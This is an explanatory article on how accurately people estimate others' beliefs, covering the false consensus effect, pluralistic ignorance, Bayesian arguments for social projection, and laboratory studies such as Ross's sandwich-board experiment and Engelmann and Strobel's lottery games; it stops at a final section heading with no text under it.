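# How accurately people predict what others believe: social projection and misperception between groups

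## What predicting other people's beliefs means and how accuracy is scored

Predicting other people's beliefs means estimating what others think without asking them, such as what share of the neighbours want a new road or how many supporters of a rival party favour lower taxes. People rely on these estimates when deciding whether to voice an opinion. Researchers in psychology, economics and political science test them by comparing guesses about a group with the members' own answers. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviews 81 papers with more than a million observations, on subjects from women's employment to tax evasion, and excludes laboratory work.

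Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, give the example of a woman who enjoys Ingmar Bergman's films and her fiancé, who does not. She thinks the films are more popular than he does. To use invented numbers, suppose that 60% of the people they know enjoy the films, and that she guesses 45% and he guesses 30%.

### The basic terms

Both guesses are second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what other people believe. If the woman based hers partly on her own taste, she engaged in social projection, which is using one's own view or trait to estimate how common it is among others. Her fiancé did the same if he based his guess partly on his dislike.

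When this pattern holds across many people, psychologists call it the false consensus effect. People who hold a view give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) stressed that the claim is relative. Someone who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few others would, and the effect requires only that the walker find the act less odd than other people do. The woman in the example underestimates how many people share her taste by 15 points, but her guess still fits the effect because the man's is lower. Many later writers use the term differently. The textbook chapter *False Consensus Effect* (Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári) defines it as overestimating how far others share one's beliefs, and by that definition she shows no false consensus.

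The "false" in "false consensus effect" doesn't necessarily mean bad reasoning. When two people give different guesses about what the same group believes, at least one is wrong, but both may have reasoned well from different evidence. There is also a Bayesian case (an argument from the rules for updating beliefs on evidence) for giving one's own view some weight. Krueger and Clement therefore use the term "truly false consensus effect" for the part of projection that goes beyond what good statistical reasoning would justify.

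Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. For example, when nobody asks a question at a lecture, each confused student sees that no hands are up and concludes that the others have understood. If everyone the couple knew guessed as the two of them do, the average guess would be 39%, and most of the circle would think a majority taste was a minority one. According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review in a social psychology journal, the false consensus effect is a correlation between people's own positions and their guesses, whereas pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the group's real average and the average its members perceive. Both can therefore occur together, as in the film example, where fans guess higher than non-fans and everyone guesses too low.

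The perception gap is the difference between the share of a group that people think holds a view and the share that reports holding it. For the whole circle, the gap is 21 points (39% against 60%).

Much of the research concerns people's guesses about an out-group, which is a group they do not belong to. A group they do belong to is an in-group. Supporters of a party are therefore an in-group to one another and an out-group to their opponents. A meta-perception is a belief about how another group sees one's own group. If Bergman's admirers think everyone else considers them snobs, that is a meta-perception, and they may be wrong about it even if they know exactly how many people enjoy the films.

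### Student cheating and the problem of the benchmark

Research on these questions began with an anonymous questionnaire on college life that 4,248 Syracuse University students filled out in 1926. The psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport reported the results in *Students' Attitudes* (1931). The more cheating in examinations a student admitted to, the more cheating that student expected of others. Katz and Allport took this as one instance of a general tendency for people to support their attitudes by believing that most of their group shares them. They thought this tendency was easiest to exploit where people knew least about what others do, feel and think, a condition they called "pluralistic ignorance".

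We can't tell from the cheating correlation who guessed more accurately without knowing the true rate of cheating, which is hard to obtain. If cheating was common at Syracuse, the students who cheated had the more accurate estimates.

Some guesses, such as estimates of a country's ethnic make-up, can be checked against objective data like the census. Bursztyn and Yang explain that for opinions, the "truth" is whatever members of the group report in a survey, so any error in the survey is also an error in the benchmark.

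Accuracy scores depend partly on whether people report their own views truthfully. Katz and Allport distinguished two requirements for this: insight, the ability to describe one's own acts and motives correctly, and candour, the willingness to do so. If either is missing, an accurate guess can look like a mistake. For example, students at Reed College, a small college in Oregon, rated on a ten-point scale how often they had stolen food from the campus canteen in the past year, and how often most Reed students had. Reed College's *Moral and Legal Issues* gives averages of 1.69 for the students themselves and 3.54 for their guesses about others. The students may have thought too badly of one another, but some may also have underreported their own thefts, in which case part of the difference is an error in the self-reports used as the benchmark.

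*A century of pluralistic ignorance* recounts that, in Katz and Allport's Syracuse study, most white fraternity members claimed to have no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to exclude them because those in favour of admission believed they were in the minority. Katz and Allport's own summary is more guarded. They observed that students often attributed such exclusions to public opinion or the fraternity's good name, and suspected that this was sometimes a rationalisation of the students' own feelings. Where that suspicion is right, the students were not privately tolerant, and the fraternity members had judged one another's views more accurately than the standard account suggests.

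Researchers can sometimes measure behaviour without relying on self-report. Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad, in *Beliefs versus Reality*, gave people a chance to lie anonymously for money and asked them what percentage of others would do so. According to Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*, most of their tests used a die. Players thought of a number, watched the roll and reported whether they had guessed right. Chance alone produces about 17 correct guesses in 100, so if 42 players in 100 report one, then about 25 of the 83 who missed have lied, a cheating rate of 30%. Researchers can estimate this rate without anyone confessing and without learning who lied. Across 31 comparisons, people's guesses about the cheating rate were too high by 13.6 percentage points on average. This is much firmer evidence of misjudgement than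 a questionnaire could provide, but the method works only for behaviour with known odds, so it cannot measure opinions on subjects such as immigration.

A survey measures a group's real norm only if the people who answer it represent the group, a condition that Reed College's *What is Pluralistic Ignorance?* includes in its account of the method. The Syracuse study largely met this condition because attendance was all but compulsory, but Katz and Allport still limited their conclusions to Syracuse students in May 1926. Political surveys seldom survey a whole population. If a party's keenest supporters answer more readily than the rest, the benchmark will be skewed toward their views, and a guess that matches the party as a whole will count as an error.

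The wording of a question and the order of its answers also affect the benchmark. Katz and Allport got a surprising number of students to admit to cheating by phrasing the question carefully. A blunter question would presumably have produced fewer admissions and made the same guesses about other students look more cynical. In preliminary trials, some students tended to tick the first statement in a list merely because it came first, so Katz and Allport gave half the students a form with the order reversed.

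Some social psychologists have concluded from such difficulties that nobody can, or should, score the accuracy of social beliefs. The psychologist Lee Jussim disagrees. In *Accuracy*, he defends the search for proper criteria on the basis of what he calls probabilistic realism. Here, it is sensible to compare the size of the benchmark's error with the size of the perception gap. A benchmark that is off by five points cannot explain a gap of thirty, though it might explain most of a gap of six. The guesses also contain measurement error, since people may find it hard to turn an impression into a percentage.

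### Scoring a guess

Researchers can score guesses against the benchmark in several ways. Let *t* be the true percentage of a group that holds a view and *g* the guessed percentage.

- The signed error is *g* − *t*. Its average over many guesses is the bias, which shows whether people lean too high or too low.
- The absolute error is the same difference without its sign, so that errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out.
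- A guess can count simply as right or wrong, depending on whether it falls within a set distance of the truth. Bursztyn and Yang set the distance at half a standard deviation (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely a set of values spreads), which lets them compare guesses about percentages with guesses about, say, income. Some experimenters also pay participants whose guesses land close enough.
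- The correlation between guesses and true shares over several issues shows whether the person knows which views are more popular and which less.
- The direction of a group difference is right if the person knows which of two groups holds the view more often, whatever the size of the difference.

Jussim sorts accuracy into two main types, discrepancy from perfection and correspondence with real differences. Signed error, absolute error and the set distance measure discrepancy, while correlation and direction measure correspondence. The same guesses can score very well on one type and very badly on the other, as an invented example shows. Maria supports one of two parties. She knows her own party's views exactly, and she guesses what share of the rival party favours each of four proposals.

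| Proposal | Rival party, true share | Maria's guess | Error | Maria's own party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road tolls | 30% | 10% | −20 | 45% |
| Rent controls | 40% | 20% | −20 | 55% |
| Longer school year | 60% | 80% | +20 | 45% |
| Compulsory voting | 70% | 90% | +20 | 55% |

Every guess is 20 points off, and the ranking is perfect. Tom supports the same party as Maria and also knows its views exactly, but he has no idea what the rival party thinks, so he answers 50% to all four questions.

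| Score | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed error | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute error | 20 points | 15 points |
| Guesses within 10 points of the truth | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Ranking of the four proposals | Perfect | None |
| Direction of the difference between the parties | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Tom and Maria both have a signed error of zero, but only because their overestimates and underestimates cancel. Tom has a smaller absolute error than Maria, though he knows nothing and she knows a good deal. A campaigner looking for the proposal most likely to win over rival supporters should ask Maria. The number of guesses that count as correct also depends on the set distance chosen, and all eight count at 20 points instead of 10. Maria always knows which party is keener on a proposal, but she believes the parties are 35 points apart on each one when the real distance is 15. Someone studying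 whether voters understand the other side could truthfully report either that she gets the direction of every difference right or that she more than doubles its size.

Krueger and Clement make a related point with film actors. Suppose that 70% of film-goers like Actor A, 70% like B, 30% like C and 30% like D, and that one film-goer likes A, B and C but not D. Guesses of 80, 80, 80 and 20 have a correlation of 0.58 with the truth. So do guesses of 60, 60, 60 and 40, because a correlation does not change when someone stretches or squeezes all the guesses around their midpoint. But the average absolute error is 20 points in the first set and 15 in the second. To separate the two cases, Krueger and Clement measure the truly false consensus effect by correlating the film-goer's own likes with the signed errors (guess minus truth). A positive value means that a person has projected too much. The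 result is 0.66 for the bolder guesses, which exaggerate how common the film-goer's own tastes are, and −0.17 for the more cautious ones, which slightly understate it.

Averaging over people raises a similar problem to averaging over issues. If half of a group guesses 40% and the other half 80%, and the truth is 60%, the average guess is perfect but every member is 20 points off. Good studies therefore also give the spread of the guesses. In the cheating experiments, 63.5% of participants guessed at least five points too high and only about a quarter guessed too low, so the average error of 13.6 points did not come from just a few people with extreme guesses. Bursztyn and Yang measure such lopsidedness by dividing the share of people on the more crowded side of the truth by the share on the other side, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.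 A ratio of 1 means that errors fall evenly on both sides, as they would if people were guessing with some random noise. A high ratio suggests a mistake that many people share.

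## Theory: when judging others by oneself is sound

Early researchers treated social projection as irrational. Krueger and Clement trace this charge, which Ross and colleagues reinforced, to two arguments. The first is that a person's own answer is a single case, so anyone who also knows something about other people has better evidence and should ignore their own answer. The second is that people who give different guesses cannot all be right. If Bergman's admirers and the rest of their circle ignored their own tastes, both groups would give the same average guess.

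The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that a person's own answer is evidence about any group the person belongs to, and that even a sample of one should change a guess substantially. People with different answers therefore start from different evidence. Dawes re-examined Ross and colleagues' data and argued that their participants were right to think their own choices were common. The usual gap between the estimates of people who chose differently was close to what statistics would justify.

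Dawes's reply also weakens the second argument. If everyone guessed 50% on every question, nobody would disagree and nearly everybody would be wrong.

### What one answer is worth

Coloured chips can illustrate Dawes's reasoning. Suppose one urn has 60% blue chips and another has 40%, and someone picks an urn at random and draws a blue chip. By Bayes's rule, the probability that this is the mostly blue urn is its probability before the draw (0.5) times the chance of drawing blue from it (0.6), divided by the overall chance of drawing blue (0.5). The blue chip therefore raises the probability from 50% to 60%.

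To represent someone who knows nothing about a group's opinion, Krueger and Clement use 101 possible urns, containing 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100% blue chips. All are equally likely (a uniform prior), so each starts with a probability of 0.0099. Drawing one blue chip raises the probability of the 80% blue urn to 0.0158, lowers that of the 20% blue urn to about 0.004, and rules out the urn with no blue chips. Multiplying each urn's share of blue by its new probability and adding the results gives an expected share of 0.67. A red chip would have given 0.33.

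A general formula covers larger samples. Draw a line from 0 to 1 and mark the group's true share at a random point on it, which is what a uniform prior amounts to. Give every member of the group a random point too, and let members agree with the view if their point lies to the left of the mark. If the mark is at 0.7, then 70% of members agree. Now ask *n* people, of whom *k* agree. Their points and the mark cut the line into *n* + 2 stretches. The next person's point is equally likely to land in any of them, because all the points fell at random. With *k* points to the left of the mark, *k* + 1 of the stretches are on that side. The chance that the next person agrees, which is also the expected share of the whole group, is therefore

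(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

A person who agrees with a view and has asked nobody else has *k* = 1 and *n* = 1, and should guess that 2/3 of people agree. A person who disagrees has *k* = 0 and *n* = 1, and should guess 1/3. Their guesses differ by 33 points, though neither has made a mistake. If every true share is equally likely, someone who follows the formula will be about 20 points off on average, while someone who ignores their own answer and always guesses 50% will be 25 points off.

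The gap should shrink quickly as people learn what others think. The table shows what a person can justifiably guess after also asking some randomly chosen others, all of whom agreed with the view.

| Others asked, all agreeing | Guess of a person who agrees | Guess of a person who disagrees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 (67%) | 1/3 (33%) | 33 points |
| 1 | 3/4 (75%) | 2/4 (50%) | 25 points |
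| 3 | 5/6 (83%) | 4/6 (67%) | 17 points |
| 20 | 22/23 (96%) | 21/23 (91%) | 4 points |

With *m* others, the gap is always 1/(*m* + 3), whatever the others said, because the two people's counts of agreeing answers differ by exactly one. Researchers can therefore test whether people who project are reasoning statistically. If they are, the gap between the two camps should nearly close once both have heard from twenty strangers. Krueger and Clement ran that test and found that the gap stayed wide.

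The figures of 2/3 and 1/3 depend on the uniform prior, which Krueger and Clement chose as the most cautious assumption for someone in complete uncertainty. People are seldom that uncertain. If a person is sure that the true share is either 40% or 60%, as with the two urns, their own answer justifies a guess of only 52% or 48%. If the possibilities are 30% and 70%, the guesses are 58% and 42%. But one answer is enough when a person knows that everyone in a group gives the same answer and doesn't know which. A visitor from another planet could find out whether humans enjoy the smell of rotting meat by asking one human, and a human could find out by smelling it. In general, the justified gap between the guesses of people who give opposite answers is the variance of the shares they think possible, divided by *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the average of those shares. The gap is 4 percentage points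 for the two urns and 33 for the uniform prior.

When the prior favours one side, a person's own answer should shift their estimate more if it falls on the other side. If a proposal has either 60% or 90% support, with equal probability, the starting guess is 75%. Someone who favours the proposal should raise their estimate to 78%, but someone who opposes it should lower theirs to 66%, because opposition was less likely.

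This reasoning assumes that a person's own view is new evidence about what others believe. If a man likes a film only because he believes that everyone likes it, he learns nothing new about others from his own opinion. Psychologists call adopting others' attributes in this way introjection. The review *On the Reduction of Self-Other Asymmetries* (2002) concludes that people are far more likely to project their attitudes onto others than to introject, so the assumption is reasonable in most cases.

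### Most people are in the majority on most issues

The urn argument concerns one question at a time, but projection can also be justified across many questions. Whenever a question splits a group unevenly, say 70 to 30, more people are in the majority than outside it. Over a long list of issues, the average person will therefore side with the majority more often than not, and projecting their own answers will usually push their guesses in the right direction. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, used this argument to re-examine the standard assumption that relying on one's own attitudes makes predictions worse.

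Krueger and Clement's four film actors show how often this works. As before, 70% of film-goers like A, 70% like B, and C and D get 30% each. If liking one actor is unrelated to liking another, the sixteen possible combinations of tastes have these probabilities:

| Actors liked | Share of film-goers | Correlation of own tastes with true shares |
|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 24% | 1.00 |
| Only A, only B, or both with one of C and D | 41% | 0.58 |
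| One of A and B with one of C and D | 18% | 0 |
| All four or none | 9% | Undefined |
| Only C, only D, or both with one of A and B | 8% | −0.58 |
| C and D only | 1% | −1.00 |

About 65% of film-goers agree with the majority about at least 3 of the 4 actors, and about 8% agree about 1 at most. About 76% disagree with the majority about at least one actor, but without further information they can't tell which one. A film-goer's best strategy is to assume that most people share their opinion of every actor. This makes them right about 2.8 of the 4 actors on average, compared with 2 if they flipped a coin.

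Krueger and Clement use three correlations to separate useful projection from excess. Each is calculated for one person over a list of items.

- **Self-validity** is the correlation between the person's own answers and the true shares. It measures how typical the person is of the group.
- **Simple projection** is the correlation between the person's own answers and the person's guesses.
- **The truly false consensus effect** is, as before, the correlation between the person's own answers and the errors in the guesses.

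The film-goer who likes A, B and C and makes the bolder guesses (80% for those three and 20% for D) has a self-validity of 0.58 and a simple projection of 1. The guesses copy the film-goer's tastes exactly, so they are as accurate as those tastes are typical. Without projection, the film-goer would have no basis for ranking the actors.

The third measure, the truly false consensus effect, shows whether a person's errors lean toward their own answers, but because it is a correlation, it doesn't reflect how large the errors are. A film-goer who likes only A and B and guesses 80% for those two and 20% for the others is off by only 10 points on every guess, but scores 1, the highest possible value. The film-goer who also likes C is off by 50 points on C and scores only 0.66. The measure should therefore be read alongside the average absolute error.

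### Where the argument fails

Projection is most misleading for people in the minority. The table below assumes that everyone follows the formula and guesses 67% or 33%, and compares their errors with those of people who always guess 50%.

| True share that agrees | Error of those who agree | Error of those who disagree | Average error | Error if everyone guesses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 points | 17 points | 17 points | 0 points |
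| 60% | 7 points | 27 points | 15 points | 10 points |
| 70% | 3 points | 37 points | 13 points | 20 points |
| 80% | 13 points | 47 points | 20 points | 30 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 57 points | 27 points | 40 points |

In the 70% row, the minority believe that 67% share their view when only 30% do, while the majority's estimate is nearly exact. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), false consensus effects are much more pronounced among people in the statistical minority. This need not mean that minorities reason worse, since the same pattern appears in the table, where everyone applies the same rule. The rule works well on average but badly for people in the minority, who can't know that they are the exceptions unless they have other evidence. Many do. A vegan or a party activist, for example, has plenty of reason to suspect that their views are unusual,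 and should project less than the formula allows.

Projection also fails when a group is evenly split. If both camps follow the formula, their estimates differ by 33 points, although the correct estimate is 50%. On average, projecting by the formula beats guessing 50% only when the majority is larger than about 63%. The further a group is from an even split, the more likely any one member is to share the majority's view. Political controversies often divide people almost evenly, and when they do, a person's own opinion is a poor guide even to the views of fellow citizens as a whole.

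A person's own answer should count for very little when better information is available. Krueger and Clement point out that the source of an observation is statistically irrelevant if the sampling is random, so a stranger's answer is as informative as one's own. Krueger and Stanke (2001), in *The Role of Self-Referent and Other-Referent Knowledge in Perceptions of Group Characteristics*, likewise start from the principle that knowledge of other individual members should shape how a person sees a group. Under the formula, two people who have seen the same good poll of 1,000 people but answer differently themselves should give estimates a tenth of a percentage point apart.

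This limits Dawes's defence. Bergman's admirer and her fiancé can both reason well and still give different guesses only while neither knows the other's taste. Once they have talked about it, each has the same two observations, one person who likes the films and one who doesn't, and with a uniform prior both should guess 50%. An engaged couple has presumably discussed this, so if they still disagree about how popular the films are, the difference must come from something else, such as what each has heard from other friends or giving their own taste too much weight.

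A person's own answer is a sample of one from their own group, so it is a much weaker guide to a group they don't belong to. It can even be evidence that the other group leans the opposite way. For example, a voter might know that two parties take opposite sides on a new proposal, with 70% support in one and 30% in the other, but have no idea which party is which. If the voter likes the proposal, their own party is more likely to be the one in favour. The voter's estimate of support should then rise from 50% to 58% for their own party and fall from 50% to 42% for the rival party. Projecting one's own view onto another group is sound when the two groups are alike, but here it would increase the error.

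### How projection makes in-groups easier to judge

In *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, Robbins and Krueger (2005) pooled the results of earlier studies and found that people projected less onto out-groups than onto in-groups. Projection onto out-groups was positive but small. This difference may help explain why people are often found to describe their own groups more accurately than other groups. DiDonato, Ullrich and Krueger proposed in 2011 that projection alone could produce this result, even if people knew no more about their own groups than about others.

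Their model assumes that most people have a positive image of themselves, that they project this image more strongly onto in-groups than onto out-groups, and that the image is a valid cue to what groups are like. The last assumption is self-validity applied to traits such as honesty or patience.

Suppose a person rates herself on a list of traits, then rates an in-group and an out-group, neither of which she has met. Her self-ratings are her only information about either group. Her accuracy about a group is the correlation between her ratings of it and its real traits, and here it equals her projection onto the group multiplied by her self-validity. As an invented example, suppose her self-validity is 0.5 for both groups, and her projection is 0.6 for the in-group and 0.2 for the out-group. Her accuracy is then 0.30 for the in-group and 0.10 for the out-group, although she has no special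 knowledge of the in-group.

The same multiplication yields two other familiar findings. If her self-ratings correlate 0.5 with how desirable the traits are, her ratings of the in-group will correlate 0.30 with desirability and her ratings of the out-group 0.10. She therefore favours her own group, although she doesn't dislike the other one. And because she projects her self-image much more strongly onto the in-group than onto the out-group, the groups look less alike to her than they may really be.

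DiDonato, Ullrich and Krueger tested the model in two experiments with minimal groups, which experimenters create on some trivial basis so that members have no history with one another. They sorted participants in two ways at once, so that two people could share one membership and differ on the other. The results supported the model. Krueger, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive reasoning model*, have since reduced it to two inputs, the positivity of the self-image and the strength of projection. From these they predict the size of the accuracy difference, in-group favouritism, the exaggeration of differences between groups, and people's tendency to rate themselves above their own group. *Projection Underlies Both Ingroup Favoritism and Subjective Growth* reports an online experiment with 300 people that used invented words in place of traits, so that participants could not know anything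 about how the groups would answer. Participants again favoured their in-group, as the model predicts.

Projection may not fully explain even these effects. A commentary on the model, *Social projection and cognitive differentiation co-explain self-enhancement and in-group favoritism*, attributes part of the favouritism to the way people tell groups apart. Krueger and colleagues accept that other processes may be at work, and suggest looking for them where the model's predictions are too high or too low. The model also assumes that people project less onto out-groups, so it cannot show whether they are right to do so.

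Whether people should project less onto an out-group depends on how the groups formed. When an experimenter assigns people at random, a participant's own answer is exactly as good a guide to one group as to the other. People who project less onto the out-group would then judge it more accurately if they assumed it was more like them. Political parties are different because people choose them partly for their views. Projecting weakly onto the other party is sensible on issues that divide the parties, but on the many questions where supporters of both parties think alike, it makes opponents seem more different than they are.

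## Laboratory experiments on projecting one's own views

People have good reason to give their own view some weight when they guess what others think, but the right weight depends on what else they know. Laboratory researchers can control much of what participants know and check whether their guesses change as they should.

### The sandwich-board study

Ross and colleagues recruited 80 Stanford undergraduates for what they described as a study of communication techniques. An experimenter asked each student to walk around campus for 30 minutes wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and to note how passers-by responded. Students could refuse and still get their course credit. Each student privately ticked a box to accept or refuse, then estimated what percentage of their peers would accept.

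| Sign | Students who accepted | Average guess of those who accepted | Average guess of those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| Repent | 50% | 64% | 23% |
| Both signs | 60% | 62% | 33% |

On average, each side thought that most students would choose as they had. Across both signs, the students who accepted estimated the acceptance rate almost exactly, and those who refused guessed 27 points too low. The refusers may still have reasoned well, because someone with a uniform prior and no evidence except their own refusal should guess 33%, as they did. The answers about the "Repent" sign are harder to justify, because the two sides' estimates were 40 points apart and the same reasoning would lead to a gap of only 33, though there were only 20 students on each side.

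Ross and colleagues also ran three questionnaire studies. In one, 104 students imagined being asked to wear the sandwich board. Those who said they would accept guessed that 61% of others would too, while those who said they would refuse guessed that 30% would accept, so in this case imagining the choice was a fair substitute for making it. Another 320 students each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice, such as whether to let a supermarket use a filmed comment in an advertisement. On average, students who chose an option thought it was 17 percentage points more popular than students who rejected it did.

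In the last questionnaire study, 80 students said which of 34 characteristics they had and estimated how common each one was among college students. For 32 of the 34, students who had the characteristic gave higher estimates than those who did not, but the size of the difference varied widely. Supporters of the women's liberation movement thought that 57% of students supported it, and the rest thought 33%. Students on the left estimated that 60% of students were left of centre, and the rest estimated 58%, perhaps because campus politics were easy to observe. Estimates did not differ reliably for everyday activities such as watching television or playing tennis.

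The students in the sandwich-board study also rated the character of two people, one who had supposedly accepted and one who had supposedly refused. Ross and colleagues added up how far the ratings on eight traits, such as shyness and cooperativeness, were from average. Refusers gave more extreme ratings to the person who accepted (140) than to the person who refused (107), while students who had accepted rated the two about equally (120 and 125). People seem to draw stronger conclusions about someone's character from a choice they would not make themselves.

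### Conditions that enlarge or shrink the effect

In 1985 Brian Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests of the false consensus effect from 23 studies. According to Zubrod and colleagues, the overall effect was highly significant and moderate in size. It was smaller when participants judged a broad population such as all adults, when they judged many items, and when they gave their own answers before estimating other people's.

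The influence of question order counts against the explanation that people exaggerate agreement to look normal. If that were so, the effect should be larger when people give their own answers before estimating other people's, because someone who has just admitted to a choice has the most reason to present it as common. Mullen and colleagues found no support for that prediction.

Zubrod and colleagues suggest that later studies should ask for few choices and put the estimates first, because this may maximise the effect. This design would help researchers detect projection, but it would overstate how strongly people project in general. The meta-analysis, published four years before Dawes's defence of projection, also did not separate the justified part of the effect from the rest.

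### Warnings, feedback and other people's answers

Krueger and Clement tried to measure the unjustified part of projection. In their first experiment, they gave 122 Brown University undergraduates 40 statements from the MMPI-2, a standard personality questionnaire whose manual lists the percentage of a national sample that agrees with each statement. The students marked whether they agreed with each statement, rated how socially desirable it was to agree, and then estimated what percentage of people would agree. Krueger and Clement chose conditions under which Mullen and colleagues had found small effects, so that any bias they found would be hard to attribute to the design.

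One group of students received no help. A second group read a warning that people who agree with a statement usually overestimate how many others agree, while people who disagree usually underestimate it, and were asked to be as accurate as possible. A third group saw the true percentage after each guess, and a fourth received both the warning and the feedback. The table gives the two correlations defined earlier, averaged over students.

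| Help given | Gap between those who agreed and those who disagreed | Simple projection | Truly false consensus effect | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 points | .31 | .12 | 22.4 points |
| Warning | 12 points | .31 | .15 | 22.5 points |
| Feedback | 11 points | .35 | .16 | 18.3 points |
| Warning and feedback | 9 points | .41 | .22 | 19.3 points |

Across all the students, the average correlation was .35 for simple projection and .16 for the truly false consensus effect. Neither the warning nor the feedback reliably reduced either correlation. On all 40 statements, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than students who disagreed, and 19 of these differences passed a strict statistical test. Krueger and Clement also checked whether the students were simply attributing desirable qualities to everyone, themselves included, but controlling for the desirability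 ratings left both correlations unchanged.

This experiment only weakly supports the paper's subtitle, which calls the bias "ineradicable". Students who received no help scored only .12 on the truly false consensus effect, which was not significant at the level Krueger and Clement had set, so there was little bias to remove. Also, the feedback could only teach students how extreme their guesses should be in general, since a student who learned that 43% of people would like to be singers still didn't know how many fear spiders. Students did learn this, as their guesses became more moderate and their errors fell by 3 or 4 points.

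The students remained poor guessers. Based on the percentages in the manual, someone who answered 50% to every statement would have been off by about 14 points on average, while the students were off by 22. Much of their error had little to do with projection. Students who often wished they were children again guessed that 69% of people felt the same, and those who didn't guessed 53%, but the actual figure was 22%. Students who said their sex lives were satisfactory guessed that 53% of people would say so, and those who didn't guessed 42%, but the actual figure was 74%.

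Nevertheless, what accuracy the students had came only from projection. The correlation between their guesses and the true percentages averaged .07, and it fell to .01 when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. Students with typical views did not project more than students with unusual ones, though they could have (the correlation between typicality and projection was .003).

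Krueger and Clement's second experiment gave students a little relevant evidence. Ninety-seven students read the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", said whether they agreed, and estimated how many people would. A computer then appeared to fetch a randomly chosen earlier participant's answer from a database, but Krueger and Clement had decided the answer in advance. The students guessed what that stranger would estimate, and then gave their own estimate again. The last column of the table applies the formula from the previous section to the two answers each student knew.

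| Student's answer | Stranger's answer | Student's average final guess | Guess by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 71% | 75% |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 59% | 50% |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 47% | 50% |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 40% | 25% |

A student's own answer moved the final guess by 21 points, and the stranger's moved it by about 10. By the formula, each should have moved it by 25, so the students gave their own answer roughly the right weight and the stranger's too little. A narrower prior would make both correct weights smaller but still equal. The students did not correct for their own projection, even though they expected strangers to project. They predicted that a stranger who agreed would guess 66% and one who disagreed would guess 48%, nearly the same difference as between their own first guesses.

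In the third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and guessed how many of those asked had accepted. They then imagined meeting one participant who had accepted, then 3, then 20, and guessed again each time. Before the imagined meetings, students who would have worn the board themselves guessed 20 percentage points higher than those who would not. After 20 acceptances in a row, they still guessed 15 points higher (67% against 52%), though by the formula the gap should have been no more than 4 points. The final guesses also fit badly with what the students had just read, because if only 52% of people had accepted, the chance of meeting 20 who had all accepted would be about two in a million.

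Another 97 students made the same series of guesses about blue chips drawn from an urn, where their own tastes could not matter. They also adjusted their guesses too slowly. After the first chip, three-quarters of them still guessed 50%, and after 20 blue chips they guessed 84%, where the formula gives 95%.

Krueger and Clement concluded that people treat their own choice as a special kind of evidence rather than as one more observation. The urn results suggest that a general tendency to react too little to samples also contributes. People with this tendency will keep most of the gap they started with, even if they give their own choice no special weight. Both tendencies may have contributed, since students adjusted their guesses even less for people than for chips.

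### When the bias disappears

Krueger and Clement had invented the strangers' answers and did not pay for accurate guesses. Experimental economists avoid deceiving participants and usually pay them according to how well they do. Engelmann and Strobel (2000) followed both practices in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, running five sessions of 16 people each. Participants made 16 choices between two options, such as taking their payment at once or a month later with 10% interest. For half of the choices, they learned what four randomly selected participants had chosen before they estimated the choices of the other eleven.

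In all five sessions, people treated their own choice as informative about others, but gave it less weight than the choice of a stranger picked at random. This is the opposite of a truly false consensus effect.

Engelmann and Strobel (2012), in *Deconstruction and reconstruction of an anomaly*, then made the same kind of information harder to find. According to their 2004 working paper, they divided 128 University of Bonn students into groups of four and gave each student 10 euros. Each student chose whether to hold a lottery, which took 2 euros from every member of the group and paid 10 euros to one of them at random. Students then estimated how many of the 12 people in three other groups had chosen the lottery, and earned 15 euros if they were exactly right.

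Once the four members of a group know all four choices, they have the same evidence, so their guesses shouldn't depend on which choice was their own. If those who chose the lottery systematically guess higher than the others in their group, they are giving their own choice too much weight.

Some students saw on their screens how many members of their group had chosen the lottery. Nine of these groups included both people who had chosen it and people who had not. Those who had chosen it guessed lower than the others in seven of the nine groups and higher in only one.

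Other students saw only their own payoff, but could work out from its last digit what the group had done. A payoff of 8 or 18 euros meant one lottery, and 6, 16 or 26 euros meant two. The bias returned among these students. In all ten mixed groups, those who had chosen the lottery guessed higher than the others, and in six of these groups the difference was more than 3 people out of 12.

Few of the students who saw only their payoff seem to have looked for the hidden information. They spent an average of 59 seconds on the second stage, compared with 77 seconds for those who saw the choices directly, and only 11 of the 48 later mentioned using their group's choices. Ten of those 11 had worked out the number correctly, so the difficulty was in thinking to work it out.

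Engelmann and Strobel also tested whether people stick to their first guesses. They asked 32 students to guess the choices of the three others in their group, then showed them the answer. Of the 23 students who had chosen the lottery, 21 expected at least two of the others to have chosen it too. Of the nine who had not, six expected at most one of the others to have chosen it. After seeing the true number, all 21 students whose guesses had been wrong adjusted in the right direction when they guessed about the other groups, and the bias did not return.

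Removing the bias did not make the guesses more accurate. Students who saw the choices directly were off by an average of 3.1 people out of 12, and 6 of 48 were exactly right. Those who saw only their payoffs were off by 2.7, and 10 of 48 were exactly right. The students who saw the choices directly apparently gave them too much weight. In groups where one person declined the lottery and the other three chose it, the one who declined guessed that 9 or 10 of the 12 outsiders had chosen it. Over the whole experiment, 61% of students chose the lottery, or about 7 in 12.

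### What reconciles the two sets of results

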